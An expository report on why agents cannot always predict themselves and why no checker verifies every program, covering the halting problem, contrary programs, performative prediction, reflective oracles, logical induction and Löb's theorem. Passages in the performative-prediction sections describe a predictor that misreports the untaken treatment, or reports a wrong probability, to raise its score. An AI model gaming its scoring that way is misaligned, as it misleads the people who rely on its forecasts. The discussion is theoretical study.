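# Self-Prediction Paradoxes and the Limits of Verifying Another Agent's Behavior

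## What does it mean to predict or verify what a program will do?

Predicting a program means stating in advance what it will do on a given occasion. Verifying it means establishing that its behavior meets a stated requirement, usually on every occasion. Engineers routinely do both. King's College London's *Handout 9 (Static Analysis)* gives the example of a compiler that works out, before a program runs, that a certain variable can never be negative, and so can omit a safety test it would otherwise have to insert. The handout also cites seL4, the core of an operating system, as real software that has been mathematically verified. Yet logicians and philosophers have proved that some kinds of prediction and verification are impossible, and some writers on artificial intelligence take those proofs to mean that nobody can vouch for an AI system from outside. Whether that follows depends on exactly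 what each proof rules out, and explaining that requires a few terms, mostly from the theory of computation.

### Agents as programs

In this report, an agent is a program that takes an input and returns an action. The input can be a single number or everything the agent has observed so far. The program's source code is its text, a finite string of symbols that determines what the program does at each step. A program is deterministic if the same text, run on the same input, always takes the same steps and returns the same action. Agents that flip coins can also be treated as deterministic if the results of the flips count as part of the input. The *subject* is the program whose behavior is in question, and the *predictor* is whoever or whatever states in advance what the subject will do.

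The most direct way to find out what a deterministic subject will do is to simulate it by running a copy on the same input, one step at a time, with the copy's actions cut off from the outside world. A program can do this as well as a person can, because source code is text that a program can take as input. Virus scanners read other programs this way, and so do interpreters, which also carry out the instructions they read. A program can also work on its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem shows how to write a program that reconstructs its own source code internally and uses it like any other data. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, counts simulation and self-reference among the properties of any language that has an interpreter and can express every computation.

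Most of the theorems also assume no limit on a program's running time or memory. Real computers limit both, but the assumption keeps the definitions simple.

### Four tasks

People who ask whether they can know what a program will do may have any of four tasks in mind.

- **Prediction:** name the exact action the subject will take on a particular input.
- **Verification:** establish that a stated property holds on every input.
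- **Falsification:** find an input on which the property fails, if there is one.
- **Estimation:** work out how often the property fails, given some assumption about how often each input turns up.

Engineers who validate cars and aircraft treat such tasks separately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates falsification from estimation and places a third task, finding the most likely failure, between them. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups falsification and estimation as sampling-based methods and covers formal methods afterwards.

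A toy agent shows how far the tasks can come apart. It looks after an archive. Its input is a request number, and it has three possible actions: KEEP, COPY and DELETE. Its program has three steps:

1. Read the request number.
2. Apply a fixed scrambling rule to that number a trillion times.
3. If the result is even, KEEP; if it is odd, COPY.

If nobody knows a shortcut for the scrambling rule, predicting what the agent will do with request 4,817 means going through the trillion rounds, and a predictor with the same hardware will finish no sooner than the agent. But verifying that the agent never deletes anything is quick, because no line of the program issues DELETE, provided the program cannot rewrite itself or run its input as code. So a person can be certain that a property holds for all of the agent's actions without being able to predict its action on even one request.

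If a line added before step 3 tells the program to DELETE when the result is exactly 7, prediction is no harder than before. Verification, which used to take only a glance at the program, now requires showing that no possible request leads to 7 after a trillion rounds of scrambling. Predicting the requests one at a time can't show this, because there are infinitely many. Falsification requires finding only one request that leads to 7, and anyone who doubts the result can run the program on that request and see the deletion. Estimation can succeed while verification fails. If one request in a billion billion leads to 7, a million random trials will almost certainly show no deletions, so the estimate that deletions are very rare will be right even though they are not impossible. King's College London quotes Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming methodology, making the same complaint about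 testing in general, that it can reveal bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

### Properties and evidence

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the subject must or must not do, such as "the agent never deletes, whatever the request". Specifications for ordinary software are similar. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes an annual contest between verification tools, in which the specifications include that a program never reaches a given function, that its integer arithmetic never overflows, and that it always terminates.

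A *behavioral property* depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written. If two programs return the same outputs on the same inputs, both have the property or both lack it. Never deleting is behavioral, but having no DELETE instruction is not, because a program whose only DELETE instruction is on a line that execution can never reach behaves exactly like the same program without that line. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) gives some less obvious examples. Never returning a number above a certain bound is behavioral, but finishing within a certain number of steps is not, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function.

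A question is *decidable* if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether a program's text contains the word DELETE is decidable. Whether the program deletes something on request 5 within its first thousand steps is also decidable, because we can run it for a thousand steps and check.

A property is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program that has it and never does so for a program that lacks it. For programs that lack it, the procedure may run forever. "Deletes on at least one request" is confirmable. We can check it by running the program on request 1 for one step, then on requests 1 and 2 for two steps each, then on requests 1, 2 and 3 for three steps each, and so on. If the program deletes on some request, this schedule will eventually reach the deletion. If it doesn't, the schedule never ends, and the person watching never learns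 that there is no deletion. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, because only its ringing is conclusive.

If a property and its opposite are both confirmable, the question is decidable, because we can run the two confirming procedures side by side until one succeeds. "Never deletes" is not decidable. Its opposite is confirmable, but no procedure confirms the property itself for every program that has it. This follows from the halting problem, the fact that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote. A test covering every even number up to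 2,000,004 found no violation. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, performed the forbidden action at step 1,001.

A *certificate* is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For "deletes on at least one request", a request number and a step count are enough, because a machine can run the program on that request for that many steps and confirm that it deletes. "Never deletes" needs a different kind of certificate, normally a proof. Checking a certificate always finishes, though the search for one may not. In the software contest's categories that support certificates, a tool must attach one to its answer, and a separate program must confirm it. In 2026 the organizers allowed fifteen minutes of computing time for the tool to produce a certificate of correctness and five minutes to check it.

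### Sound, complete, and free to abstain

A *checker* is a program that reads another program and judges whether its behavior meets a specification. Write C(p) for the answer of checker C on program p. Then

- C is *sound* if C(p) = yes implies that p meets the specification;
- C is *complete* if, whenever p meets the specification, C(p) = yes.

A checker that approves an archive agent exactly when its text contains no DELETE instruction is sound but incomplete, because it rejects a harmless agent whose DELETE line never runs. A checker that approves every program is complete, and one that approves none is sound ("vacuously" so, in the terms of Cousot and colleagues), but both are useless. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, and the usefulness of a sound checker depends on how many good programs it approves.

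Soundness is practical because a checker may return "don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". (Cousot and colleagues drop the "no", so their verifiers either prove a claim or abstain.) A checker can in principle do without "don't know" if the question is decidable. On an undecidable question, a checker that may not abstain will approve a violation, raise a false alarm or never answer for some programs, and there is no way to tell in general which programs those are. A sound checker that may abstain fails only on programs it does not approve, which makes its failures visible, but some of those programs are fine.

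The contest's scoring penalizes wrong answers much more heavily than it rewards correct ones. A tool earns 2 points for correctly proving that a program meets its specification and loses 32 if the proof is wrong. It earns 1 point for correctly reporting a violation and loses 16 for a false alarm. Giving no answer scores zero. Under these rules, a guess of either kind raises the expected score only if it has more than a 94 percent chance of being right, so a tool that cannot settle a task does better to give no answer. According to Beyer and Strejček, the overall winner for C programs solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks and gave 10 wrong answers. More than half of the tasks ended without a confirmed verdict.

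### The order of two phrases

Compare two sentences:

- For every checker there is a program that it misjudges.
- There is a program that every checker misjudges.

Much of the subject depends on the order of "for every" and "there is", because swapping them can change a claim's meaning while leaving its words nearly the same. If for every lock there is a key that opens it, it does not follow that there is one key that opens every lock.

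For specifications such as "never deletes", every checker misjudges some program, provided that misjudging includes failing to give the right answer. But there is no program that every checker misjudges. Any program either meets the specification or does not, so either a checker that always answers yes or one that always answers no is right about it.

That proof may seem unsatisfying, since a checker that is right by luck gives no information. A better version starts from a sound checker C and a harmless program p that C fails to approve. A new checker can then approve p and otherwise do whatever C does. It is still sound because p is harmless, so every harmless program has some sound checker that approves it. But whoever builds the new checker must already know that p is harmless, and nobody knew that about the Goldbach program. Repeating this patch also never produces a sound checker that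 approves every harmless program. Pérez-Acle shows that for any sound checker of "never perform the forbidden action", patched or not, one can construct a harmless program, about as long as the checker, that the checker does not approve.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research center in Cambridge, relied on the same distinction in its reply to a paper which argued that no one could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what this program will do, even if no method can predict what every program will do. The reply compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

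### Two families of argument

Two families of argument show the limits on prediction and verification. In the first, an agent that learns a prediction of its choice before it acts can do the opposite, so no agent can always predict itself. The second, whose best-known examples are the halting problem and Rice's theorem, shows that no single procedure can correctly judge the behavior of every program.

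## Why can't an agent always predict its own choice?

Suppose someone has written a procedure, PREDICT, that takes an agent's source code and an input and works out which of two actions, 0 or 1, the agent will return. An agent that could always predict its own choice would contain a procedure like this, at least for its own code. Nothing then stops a programmer from building the following agent around it:

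1. Write out the source code of this very program and call it c.
2. Run PREDICT on c and the current input, and call the result P.
3. If P is 0, return 1. If P is 1, return 0.

This is a *contrary program* (philosophers call it a counterpredictive device), which obtains a prediction about itself and then does the opposite. Line 3 sets its output A to not-P, where P is the prediction. The prediction is correct only if P = A, so a correct prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 does.

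Although the equation has no solution, the contrary program can exist, and it does something definite for any PREDICT that someone can actually write. If PREDICT returns 0 for every agent, the contrary program always returns 1, so the prediction about it is always wrong. A PREDICT that never gives a wrong answer cannot return 0 or 1 here. It might run forever, in which case line 2 never ends and the agent never acts. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, write the construction as a set of equations and conclude that the predictor loops forever, because they assume from the start that it makes no mistakes. PREDICT could also return "don't know", and line 3 would then need a third case. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, allows for this option, concluding that an agent that has to say what it will decide must sometimes either get it wrong or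 admit that it does not know.

### The halting problem

The standard proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same construction. Suppose a procedure could always correctly determine whether a program halts on a given input. We could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p, uses the procedure to find out whether p halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. That is, q loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p would run forever.

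A table shows why this fails. Each row is a program, and each column is an input text. The entries are made up.

| Program | Input p₁ | Input p₂ | Input p₃ | Input p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | **halts** | runs on | halts | halts |
| p₂ | halts | **halts** | runs on | halts |
| p₃ | runs on | runs on | **runs on** | halts |
| p₄ | halts | runs on | halts | **runs on** |
| q | runs on | runs on | halts | halts |

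The bold entries on the diagonal show what each program does when given its own text, and q's row reverses each of them. So q differs from p₁ in the first column, from p₂ in the second, and so on through a list of all programs. But q is a program, so it must be on the list, and its entry in its own column would have to be the reverse of itself, which is P = not-P again. The only assumption was that the halting procedure exists, so no such procedure exists. Building a case that differs from each item on a list at one point is called *diagonalization*.

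Textbooks usually credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. According to Hamkins and Nenu's *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), the paper contains neither that proof nor the word "halt". Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved it undecidable whether a machine would keep printing digits forever. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since his paper supplied nearly all the ingredients.

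Lloyd numbers all the possible decision-makers and defines f(d, k) as the answer that d gives to problem k, or "fail" if d never reaches one. No program computes f for every d and k, so an agent has no general way to work out what it will decide, or even whether it will decide at all.

### Why self-knowledge is not the obstacle

Program q received its own text as an input, but the contrary program has to produce its own text in line 1 without being given it. This is possible, though it can look impossible because a text that contained a full copy of itself and anything else would be longer than itself. If line 1 were impossible, the trouble with self-prediction might just be that no agent can know itself completely.

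Kleene's recursion theorem shows that line 1 is possible. For any program T that takes a program text and some data x as inputs, there is a program e that, when run on x, does exactly what T does when run on e's own source code and x.

The construction is short. For any program text p, let SELF(p) be the program that stores p and, on data x, runs p with p itself and x as the two inputs. Producing SELF(p) from p is routine text editing. Now let B be the program that, on inputs p and x, works out the text SELF(p) and then runs T on that text and x. Finally, let e be SELF(B). Then

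e(x) = B(B, x) = T(SELF(B), x) = T(e, x).

So e stores only a part of itself, B, and a rule for rebuilding the whole from B. To get the contrary program, let T be the program that runs PREDICT on its two inputs and returns the opposite of PREDICT's answer.

Hamkins and Nenu use the theorem to show that no program can correctly add every pair of numbers when each number is given as a program that lists its decimal digits. Suppose one number is 0.222…, with 2s forever. The program for the other number starts listing 0.777… while it runs the supposed adding program on both numbers' programs, including its own text. If the answer begins 0.999…, it switches from 7s to 8s, which forces a carry and pushes the true sum above 1. If the answer begins 1.000…, it switches to 0s, and the true sum falls below 1. If the adding program never outputs a first digit, the 7s continue forever. The adding program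 therefore gives a wrong answer or none, as in the case of the contrary program.

The program in that example has its own complete text, which determines every digit it will ever produce. But the adding program can't give it a forecast that stays correct once it has reacted to that forecast.

### Simulations inside simulations

A second obstacle is that an agent may never finish predicting itself if it does so by running its own source code. Suppose an agent simulates itself on the current input, waits for the copy's answer and returns the same answer. Either 0 or 1 would be consistent, because the agent never contradicts the prediction. But the copy runs the same code, so it starts by simulating another copy, which does the same, and no copy ever returns an answer.

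An agent cannot predict its choice by simulating its entire run step by step, because the run would never finish. Suppose the agent needs 100 steps for its own work and 10 steps to simulate each step. If its whole run takes T steps, simulating that run takes 10T, so T must be at least 10T + 100, which is impossible for any positive T. Even if simulating each step took only one step, T would have to be at least T + 100, which is also impossible.

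A deadline changes how self-simulation fails but doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose the agent must stop after 1,000,000 steps, each level reserves 100 steps for its own work, and simulating one step takes 10 steps. The agent can then simulate 99,990 steps of its copy. That copy can simulate 9,989 steps of the next, which leaves 988 steps for the third copy and 88 for the fourth. The fourth copy runs out of steps before finishing its 100 steps of work. A programmer could have it return 0 by default and pass that answer back up the chain. But the agent would then have predicted what it would do with a limit of 99,990 steps, not its actual limit of 1,000,000.

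The two obstacles are independent. If an infallible source gave the contrary program a prediction without any computation, the regress would disappear, but the program would still make the prediction false. The agreeable agent faces only the regress, which blocks only one method of prediction, full simulation. If every branch of an agent's code ends in "return 1", the agent can predict its next action by reading the code.

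Claims about how much effort self-prediction takes often overlook shortcuts that work for a particular agent. Lloyd proves a version of the diagonal argument with a time limit, in which every decision-maker has T steps and failing to answer counts as "no". Reversing the answers on the diagonal shows that no general method can predict all of these decisions within T steps. Lloyd concludes more broadly that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance, including the decision-maker, must put in at least as much effort as the decision itself takes. The proof shows only that a method that works for every decision-maker must *sometimes* take longer than the decision-maker does. A method made for one agent may be much faster.

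### Popper and MacKay

In 1950, before the halting proof had its present form, Karl Popper argued against the idea that a sufficiently well-informed intelligence could calculate the whole future, in a two-part paper called *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. Popper required the predictor to be a physical part of the world it predicts, so it eventually has to predict itself. As Takács recounts in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper found both a physical and a logical obstacle to this. The logical one came from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. In a 1957 preface, quoted in the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper stated that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or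 a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, called the point about calculators reasonable.

A machine can sometimes predict itself correctly, for example by printing "my next output is 0" and then printing 0. The argument from Gödel doesn't rule out self-prediction for every machine either. It concerns a machine that must forecast how it will answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information, but an engineer can build a machine that answers all such questions with an error message, which is easy to forecast. The weaker claim that no predictor inside the world can predict everything, including itself, still holds. Popper also concluded that the physical world is not deterministic, even under classical physics. According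 to Takács, most later authors conclude only that determinism does not guarantee predictability. The contrary program supports their view, since each of its steps follows from the one before, yet it still makes its prediction of itself false.

In 1960, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to brain research, asked whether a person would have to believe a prediction of her own choice. He granted for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork. Suppose that observers scan Ann's brain without disturbing it, calculate that she will choose tea, and seal the prediction in an envelope. Their calculation is for a brain that has not read the prediction. If Ann reads it and believes it, her brain is in a different state, and the calculation no longer applies. The observers could instead look for a prediction that will come true if she believes it, say "coffee". But if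 she doesn't believe it, nothing guarantees that she will choose coffee, and she makes no mistake in rejecting it. In MacKay's terms, neither prediction has an unconditional claim on Ann's belief, because neither is one that she would be both right to believe and wrong to reject.

The contrary program is designed to contradict predictions, but the argument about Ann requires only that believing something changes her brain. This makes the argument very strong when applied to a prediction of her complete brain state, which would have to include the effect of her believing it. The argument applies to a prediction of her choice alone only if the choice depends on the belief. If Ann will have tea whatever she has read, then the prediction "tea" is true and she would be wrong to reject it.

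Takács overlooks this difference in adapting a later lecture of MacKay's. In Takács's version, a man named Peter reads a prediction of his own decision from a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, and Takács concludes that Peter can never know his decision in advance. But a changed brain can still make the same decision, so this shows only that the prediction *may* fail.

MacKay also held that the choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, and that this leaves room for freedom in a mechanical brain. Critics, including the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, rejected that step. For example, if Ann never opens the sealed envelope and chooses tea, the observers were right all along, and her choice was settled before she made it.

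### What the argument needs

The contradiction arises only if the subject learns the prediction, or can compute it, before acting (*revelation*), and is disposed to do the opposite. If PREDICT needs ten minutes and the agent has to act within five, line 3 never runs, and the prediction may turn out to be true. A subject that ignores predictions does not falsify them by learning them, and some predictions remain true even when the subject reacts to them. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, therefore thinks that the paradox establishes only something obvious, that nobody can predict an action while acting to disprove the prediction. That is fair for a single stubborn agent, but the table of programs adds the less obvious result that one such agent is enough to rule out any procedure that predicts every agent correctly.

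An agent can be unable to predict its own choice without having free will. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth use the contrary program to argue for a mind outside physics and conclude that no machine can simulate free will. But their contrary agent is itself a program that runs the predictor and swaps 0 and 1, which any computer that can run the predictor can do. The argument doesn't need chance either, since none of these programs uses randomness, and it needs very little intelligence. The philosopher Michael Scriven later made the predictor and the contrary subject two separate parties. Takács illustrates that version with a simple circuit called the Negator, which lights a red bulb if the predictor has pressed the blue button and a blue bulb if it has pressed the red one.

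## When can an agent predict itself without contradiction?

An agent can read a prediction of its own behavior and still make it come true if the prediction allows for the agent's reaction. Suppose the archive agent must announce each morning what share of the day's requests it will copy, and a high announcement makes it copy less to save disk space. If it announces a share x, it copies 0.8 − 0.6x. Announcing 80 percent leads it to copy 32 percent, and announcing 32 percent leads it to copy about 61 percent. But if it announces 50 percent, it copies 50 percent. A prediction that stays true after the subject has reacted to it is a *fixed point*. The agent can find this one by solving x = 0.8 − 0.6x, without simulating itself.

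### When a fixed point exists

Economists faced the same problem with public forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because an authoritative forecast changes the behavior it predicts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, replied that a correct public forecast can still exist.

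Let R(x) be the outcome when everyone knows the forecast x, where x and R(x) both lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous (has no jumps), then at least one forecast x is correct, meaning that R(x) = x. On a graph of R, these correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because R(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because R(1) is at most 1. Since the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts made up of several numbers, such as the probabilities of several outcomes.

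If R jumps, there may be no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Any prediction above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent, and any other prediction leaves it at 90, so no prediction is correct. If a model learns from the outcomes, its predictions will keep moving back and forth across the threshold. If training instead finds the most accurate prediction, the model will predict exactly 70 percent, the highest prediction that doesn't trigger extra care, and these patients won't receive it.

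The hospital could ask for two predictions, one for each treatment. Both can be correct, because neither depends on which treatment the hospital picks. But a predictor scored only on the treatment the hospital chooses can gain by misreporting the other. It does best by predicting 90 percent without extra care and a higher figure with it, so that the hospital withholds the care and the 90 percent prediction is accurate. Hudson proves that this incentive disappears if two or more predictors compete for a fixed total score.

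### When there are several

Continuity guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Its readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability becomes

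f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10, 60 or 90 percent, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. The facts about the bank and its customers don't determine which one it will publish. Publishing 90 percent is as honest and accurate as publishing 10 percent, but it makes a bank run nine times as likely. If the newspaper instead keeps revising its forecast to match the latest actual probability, the result depends on its first forecast. Forecasts that start just below 60 percent drift down to 10, and those that start just above it drift up to 90.

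*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a predictor that knows how a single agent reacts to predictions can also control that agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true. The agent's protection is in how it reacts, since that determines which predictions would come true.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't ensure that a predictor reports a fixed point, even if there is only one. A *proper scoring rule* gives honest probabilities the highest average score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Under one such rule, the score is twice the probability assigned to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the assigned probabilities. Suppose that publishing a probability p makes the actual probability 0.35 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 70 percent, and reporting it scores 0.58 on average. Reporting 100 percent raises the actual probability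 to 85 percent, so the report is wrong, but it scores 0.70 on average because the outcome is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty, and that under fairly mild assumptions the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. Repeatedly retraining a predictor on the outcomes of its last forecast avoids the problem, because it can only settle where forecast and outcome agree. In this example it settles at 70 percent.

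### Reflective oracles

The contrary program has no fixed point, and predicting a probability instead of a 0 or 1 does not by itself give it one. If the program returns 1 when the predicted probability of a 1 is below one half, and 0 otherwise, the actual probability jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, much as the risk of death does in the hospital example.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, close the gap by allowing random answers at the threshold. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question for any program that consults it. Here the question consists of a program M and a number p, and it asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle, even about itself. For programs that always stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle is *reflective* if it follows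 these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, at random if need be.

Let M be the program that queries the oracle about whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns 1 minus the answer. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so 1 − a would be 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − a were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, so 1 − a would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So a must be 1/2. The oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M returns the opposite, so it returns 1 exactly half the time.

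Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can follow the rules for every program at once, even though the programs can ask about each other in endless loops. The proof uses a generalization of Brouwer's theorem that applies when each point leads to a set of permitted points. At the threshold, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. On a graph, a vertical line therefore replaces the jump and crosses the diagonal.

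The oracle also removes the regress of nested simulations, because a program can consult it instead of running a copy. In one example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both are ordinary programs that have each other's source code, they can't both predict each other correctly, and if each simulates the other, neither ever finishes. With a reflective oracle, each can find its best choice with a single query, and both choose heads half the time. That is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In games with several equilibria, different reflective oracles produce different ones, so the choice of oracle determines which fixed point results.

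M can determine that it returns 1 half the time, but it can't predict what it will return on a particular run. Querying the oracle twice doesn't help, because the two answers are independent.

No program can replace the oracle. If a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering 1 to within one third, a new contrary program could run that calculation for the question about itself, return 0 if the result was above one half, and return 1 otherwise. It would toss no coins, so its probability of returning 1 would be either 0 or 1, and the oracle would have to give the corresponding answer every time. The calculation would then reveal that answer, and the program would return the opposite. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracles are nevertheless *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce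 a series of guesses that approach the right answer, although no one can tell when a guess is close enough.

Researchers have used these oracles to study agents that learn to predict themselves. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning ahead, and picks the next action that looks best if those predictions hold. The argument that it learns to act well requires its own way of acting to be among the hypotheses it considers about itself, but Catt's group did not construct a set of hypotheses that meets this requirement. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), though they leave another technical condition of the argument open. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)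 also constructs such a set, both with reflective oracles and with a new variant of them. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players all share one oracle, but they consider the assumption sensible for an agent predicting itself.

### A sentence about its own probability

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no oracle. It is a method by which an ordinary program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revise those probabilities day by day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the method by treating the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means that anyone may buy or sell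 a share for 30 cents. The program is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits from it.

The program's prices are the results of a computation, so mathematical statements can refer to them. For each day n, let S be the statement "on day n, the price of S is below 50 cents". If the price is 30 cents, S is true, and a buyer makes 70 cents. If the price is 80 cents, S is false, and a seller keeps the 80 cents. A trader could make unlimited profits by buying if the price were well below 50 cents on infinitely many days, or by selling if it were well above 50 cents on infinitely many days. The price must therefore approach 50 cents as n grows.

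However close the price gets to 50 cents, S is still either true or false on each day, and a trader who could tell 49.99 cents from 50 would profit every time. The definition rules this out by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. A trader who buys a lot at 40 cents and sells a lot at 60 must trade less and less as the price nears some point in between. This restriction removes the jump for the inductor, as random answers do for the oracle.

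The inductor predicts its own prices better when the question is less paradoxical. Suppose an efficient program writes one statement for each day, and consider the claim that the inductor's price for that day's statement is between 60 and 70 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities the inductor gives such claims approach 1 when the claims are true and 0 when they are false, except when the price is almost exactly 60 or 70 cents. The inductor also learns to trust its future prices, but only to a limited precision. It can't trust them exactly because, if S were instead about tomorrow's price, learning today that tomorrow's price will be above 50 cents should convince the inductor that S is false.

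These results hold only in the long run, and the known guarantees about how fast the errors shrink are poor. The method also uses computing power very inefficiently, and it assigns probabilities without choosing actions. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't know whether it gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent that knows its own choice needs such answers to compare that choice with the alternatives.

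### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

This difficulty is easier to see when an agent reasons only by proof. In a formal system with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs, let □P mean "the system proves P". By *Löb's theorem* (1955), if the system proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P, even though □P → P only asserts that a proof of P can be trusted. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, because it rules out a proof of 0 = 1. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so by the theorem it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

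The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as the contrary program. Assume the system proves □P → P, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. If the system proves L, it also proves □L, because it can check the proof. From L and □L it gets P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P, it proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L, and therefore also □L.
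4. From □L and □L → P, it gets P.

Demski and Garrabrant use the theorem to explain the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which simply pays out whichever bill it takes. Its program is:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
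2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

This agent takes the $5 if its proof search is long enough, even though it looks like an agent that will take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets $0". If P is provable, the agent will find the proof and take the 5. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in standard logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it then proves P, and a long enough search will find a proof.

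Everything the agent has proved is true, including what it can infer about its own action. Its prediction of itself is a kind of fixed point, since the proof leads to the action that makes what it proved true. The agent's mistake is to treat "if I take the $10, I get $0" as information about what the $10 is worth, when the statement is true only because the agent won't take it. An agent that reasons with probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, its expected payoff given that it does is 0 divided by 0.

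Demski and Garrabrant see the problem as a sign that nobody can yet define "what would happen if I did this" for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They don't expect future machines to struggle with choosing between two bills.

### Proposed repairs

The program above treats the two bills differently, because it takes the 10 only by default. A fairer version searches for a proof of what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. This works here because the true payoffs are very easy to prove. But a misleading proof can also be short, and it hardly gets longer as the world becomes more complicated. A proof that calculates the true payoffs does get longer, so in a complicated enough world the agent finds the misleading proof first.

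Another proposal is to make the agent slightly uncertain, for example about whether its hardware will work. But an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty can also make the agent compare its options badly. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may expect a right turn to go badly because the agent would be malfunctioning, and keep turning left for that reason alone.

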